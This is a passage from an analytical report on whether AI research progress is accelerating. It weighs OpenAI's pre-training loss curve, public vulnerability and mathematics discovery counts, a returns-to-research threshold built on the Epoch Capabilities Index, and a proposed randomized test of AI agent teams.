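|---|---|
| More effort | Effort grows faster in every activity, and efficiency speeds up in proportion |
| More computing power | The extra gains shrink or vanish when old and new methods get the same computing power |
| A changed research mix | Effort grows faster in some activities than in others, but a doubling of effort in any one activity yields as much as before |
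| Higher returns within activities | A doubling of effort in the same activity yields more than before |
| Delayed results | A burst of gains follows a quiet period, and the average over both is ordinary |

### A sudden fall in pre-training loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes loss as a shared measure of AI progress. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI tested 13 models, before any reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample of its own code.

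In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted these losses against release dates and fitted two line segments that meet in February 2026. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio of seven depends on an unusually slow first period. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That drop of 0.08 is slightly larger than the first line's total fall of about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell a long way from GPT-5.3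 onwards.

Some of the plateau may come from the measurement. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens starting with GPT-4o. If the new method produces 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the text equally well has a loss per token about 5% higher. At GPT-4's level that is nearly 0.05, enough to hide two years of progress at the slower rate, though OpenAI may have corrected for the change. Don't Worry About the Vase also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, but the blog doubts that an artefact explains the fall.

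Differences in training data are another complication. Patel and Han rejected loss on a fixed text as a measure when they compared data and model recipes for the Dwarkesh Podcast, because their models were trained on different datasets. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it is no better at anything else.

Even a perfect measure of loss would not give algorithmic efficiency. The usual scaling law is

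loss = L₀ + k · (A·T)^(−a)

where L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, A is algorithmic efficiency, T is the computing power used for training, and k and a are constants. A tenfold larger training run lowers loss exactly as much as a tenfold gain in efficiency. If A·T grows at a steady rate, the gap above L₀ shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly falls get smaller. An accelerating fall therefore means that A·T is growing faster, but either factor could be responsible.

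Suppose, using invented values, that L₀ is 0.40 and that each doubling of A·T closes 5% of the remaining gap to L₀. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics, then takes about 6.8 doublings of A·T. If training runs grew 32-fold, or five doublings, efficiency doubled only 1.8 times. If they grew fourfold, or two doublings, efficiency doubled 4.8 times. If research effort doubled twice over the same period, r would be 0.9 in the first case and 2.4 in the second.

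Two OpenAI models illustrate this ambiguity. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, but achieved it largely through size. If GPT-5.5 needed much less training compute, the difference is a gain in efficiency, but training compute figures for recent models are scarce.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Reinforcement learning produced much of that difference. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss has risen 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75% (Ivanov, *At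 fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*). If closed models are similar, about half of recent progress would not appear in a loss curve.

### Agents or a backlog?

Improving pre-training was expected to be hard for agents because full-size tests are slow and expensive. If agents caused the fall in loss, that would be evidence against the prediction that gains concentrate in research with fast feedback.

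The timing suggests that agents did not start the fall in loss, which began with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's staff credited Codex with key pre-training insights only for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's forecast also suggests this, since Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of pre-training advances, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Agents may still have helped earlier by writing code and monitoring training runs, which would raise effort without contributing ideas.

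gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Around March 2026 it fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used the computing power it had accumulated for a few larger runs in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model of that time, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so the schedule is feasible. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat and criticizes METR's analysis for omitting it.

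A backlog would badly distort a yearly estimate of r. Suppose research effort doubles every year, while pre-training efficiency stays flat for two years and then doubles three times in the third. The yearly estimates are 0, 0 and 3, although the value for the whole period is 1. OpenAI's shift of attention makes this distortion worse, because its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. When the company returns to pre-training, measured returns jump even if no activity has become more productive.

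Whether or not a backlog explains it, the fall is weak evidence against the fast-feedback prediction. It shows only that slow research can suddenly advance, which nobody disputed. The evidence would be stronger if the rapid fall continued in 2027, after OpenAI had used up its stored ideas and spare computing power, and if records showed which improvements agents found.

The causes are also uncertain for broader measures of capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. Progress stayed steady on the fourth, WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions.

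nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at each company separately in November 2026. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's, because agents were still poor in 2024. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reasoning training later. If coding agents were the main cause, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, and nostalgebraist sees only one break for each company.

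Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI labour was responsible should conclude that the same effort now produces more progress. Davidson gives reinforcement learning as an example of progress becoming easier.

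Under the growth equation, if λ is 0.5, doubling research effort should raise the pace of progress by 41%. If the pace doubles instead, something else must account for the remaining factor of 1.41. Higher returns could explain it, but so could larger training runs or a new method whose easy gains will soon run out. The argument therefore supports higher returns during the speed-up more than it supports a lasting rise in r with a fixed stock of chips.

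### Discoveries in public records

Public records offer a way to check for changes without relying on what laboratories say about themselves. For METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, AI agents collected historical series of discoveries in software security, mathematics and optimization, and METR looked for a change in slope around January 2026. The series include discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, so they capture work by people who used AI without mentioning it, but they cannot show what caused a change. METR warns that the data probably still contain mistakes.

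The sharpest change was in reports of security vulnerabilities.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Share marked as AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 1.3% |

In one database, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose by 10% from the previous six months to the first half of 2026, while all reported vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Exploitation can come months or years after a report, so delay may explain part of the difference.

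We can learn little about returns from these counts without a record of effort. cURL's reports were arriving about eight times as fast as in 2025, which is three doublings. If the effort spent on searching also rose eightfold, λ is 1. If it rose 64-fold, which is six doublings, λ is 0.5. A large rise in effort is plausible, since Anthropic alone announced up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

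Mathematics also seems to have sped up, though METR found this harder to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but discoveries may not have risen at the same rate. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture.

The seven optimization series showed no clear change in trend. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a commercial solver for planning problems, gained 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in its last four annual releases. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly, an AI system cut the record by about 23%, which is not exceptional for that contest.

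METR proposes four possible reasons for the differences between fields: spending on AI, how hard the work is for language models, how much people disclose, and the quality of the data. Disclosure matters most for AI research. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made generating text more than 15% more efficient, a gain that none of the seven series would record. Outsiders may also have weaker tools, because Anthropic limited the help that the public version of Fable 5 gives with building frontier models.

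Quick, well-measured optimization did not speed up, while slow pre-training did. On their face, these results contradict the fast-feedback prediction. But the two records are hard to compare, because one covers public contests and the other covers a single company with far more computing power. METR also notes that fields that measure progress with a single number tend to be those where checking a result takes few resources. The optimization series therefore contain almost no slow research to compare with the quick kind.

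### How close is the feedback loop to the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question from the other direction and ask how much AI would have to help for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is

r · u · m > 1

where r is the returns exponent, u is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and m is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.72. (The letters u and m replace the paper's elasticity symbols.) They set r at 1 and m at 6.5, so u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

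With these values, doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15%, 4.5 points roughly double it. When r is 1, doubled effort eventually doubles efficiency again, which is just enough to sustain the loop.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. AI did not clearly benefit engineers at that time, but Anthropic's staff later reported that it made them four times as productive. Spreading that gain over the 16 points gives (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.087 per point. Each doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by about 48%, too little to produce the next doubling.

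The threshold depends on r, so a composition effect could matter as much as better agents. The table shows the total gain in research effort over the same 16 points that would meet the condition for several values of r.

| Returns exponent | Source of the value | Required gain per ECI point | Required gain over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | Agents at 5% of research spending and growing fast | 21% | 29-fold |
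| 1.00 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% | 12-fold |
| 1.39 | Chan and colleagues | 11% | 6-fold |
| 1.90 | Ho and Whitfill, language models from papers | 8% | 3.7-fold |

The reported fourfold gain would be enough if the exponent were 1.9. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes human labour, which is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one third and computing power does not grow, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

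The gain per point is expected to rise because more capable models help researchers more. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Recent evidence fits this expectation. In tests of choosing the next step in a research project, Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time, while Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

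An average over 16 points can fail to show such a rise. Suppose the first eight points made researchers 1.3 times as productive and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. The early points would be worth 3% each and the later ones 14%, close to the threshold. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and describe it as a first draft.

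### Records for each activity

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, the number of staff by seniority and role, and total research spending adjusted for changing prices. They also want the computing power used for experiments and for running AI researchers, broken down by research area and over time. No public data show what share of research spending goes to running AI researchers.

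Isolating a composition effect also requires knowing the gain from each activity. A company could measure this by putting last year's kernels or data back into its current training program and recording how much efficiency falls. Given the effort, computing power and gain for each activity, researchers could use the formula to predict the aggregate exponent and compare it with the measured value. In the earlier three-activity example, faster growth in kernel work should lower the exponent from 1.14 to 0.96. If the measured value is 0.80, the changed mix explains 0.18 of the fall, and the other 0.16 must come from lower returns, scarce computing power or delay.

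These measurements have to hold computing power fixed. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows why with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But at the 2025 scale, the 2026 methods reduce the operations needed by only a factor of 2.5, and the rest of the gain came from the larger run.

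Davidson considers this bias small, but when r is near the threshold, it can change which side r falls on. For example, if research effort tripled that year, r is 1.10 by the usual calculation and 0.83 at a fixed scale.

Companies have a reason to keep such figures private. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's October assessment were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so access alone would not settle the question.

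Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would add more than further analysis of historical data, and they propose three kinds. The first would measure the gains from better data and better algorithms separately, as Patel and Han have since done for small models. The second would randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare how much they discover. The third would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They acknowledge that this third kind may need as much computing power as a frontier training run, which few organizations have.

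Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying labour as well as computing power, using AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. A company could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still. Asking this separately for each activity would give a rough first indication of where the returns differ.

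### A randomized test

A direct test would assign agents to activities at random. Ninety identical teams of agents could start from the same frozen training program, with 30 working on kernels, 30 on data and 30 on architecture. Rules about which files a team may edit would keep the activities separate. Within each activity, ten teams would get $2,500 each, ten $10,000 and ten $40,000, including the cost of their experiments. The test would cost about $1.6 million.

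Random assignment matters because laboratories normally send agents where they expect them to do well. A simple comparison of activities then mixes the returns to the work with the managers' choices. The several budgets show how quickly gains level off, as in this invented result:

| Activity | Efficiency gain at $2,500 | At $10,000 | At $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| Data | 2% | 5% | 9% |
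| Architecture | 0% | 3% | 12% |

A test with only the smallest budget would rank kernels first and architecture last, the reverse of the order at the largest budget. The evaluators would have to repeat each measurement many times, as METR did for the speedrun. They would also have to try the best changes on a much larger model, where architecture changes may help more and changes from other activities may help less.

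Estimating activity exponents from the curves also requires knowing how much effort went into each activity before the test, which would have to come from the company's own records. But a second round can show whether returns are changing. Half of the new teams would start from the original program and half from one that includes the first round's improvements. If the same agents gain less on the improved program, they have used up some of the easy ideas. If newer agents gain more on the original program, agents have become better at that activity. If architecture teams gain more when they start with the improved kernels, progress in kernels is helping architecture research.
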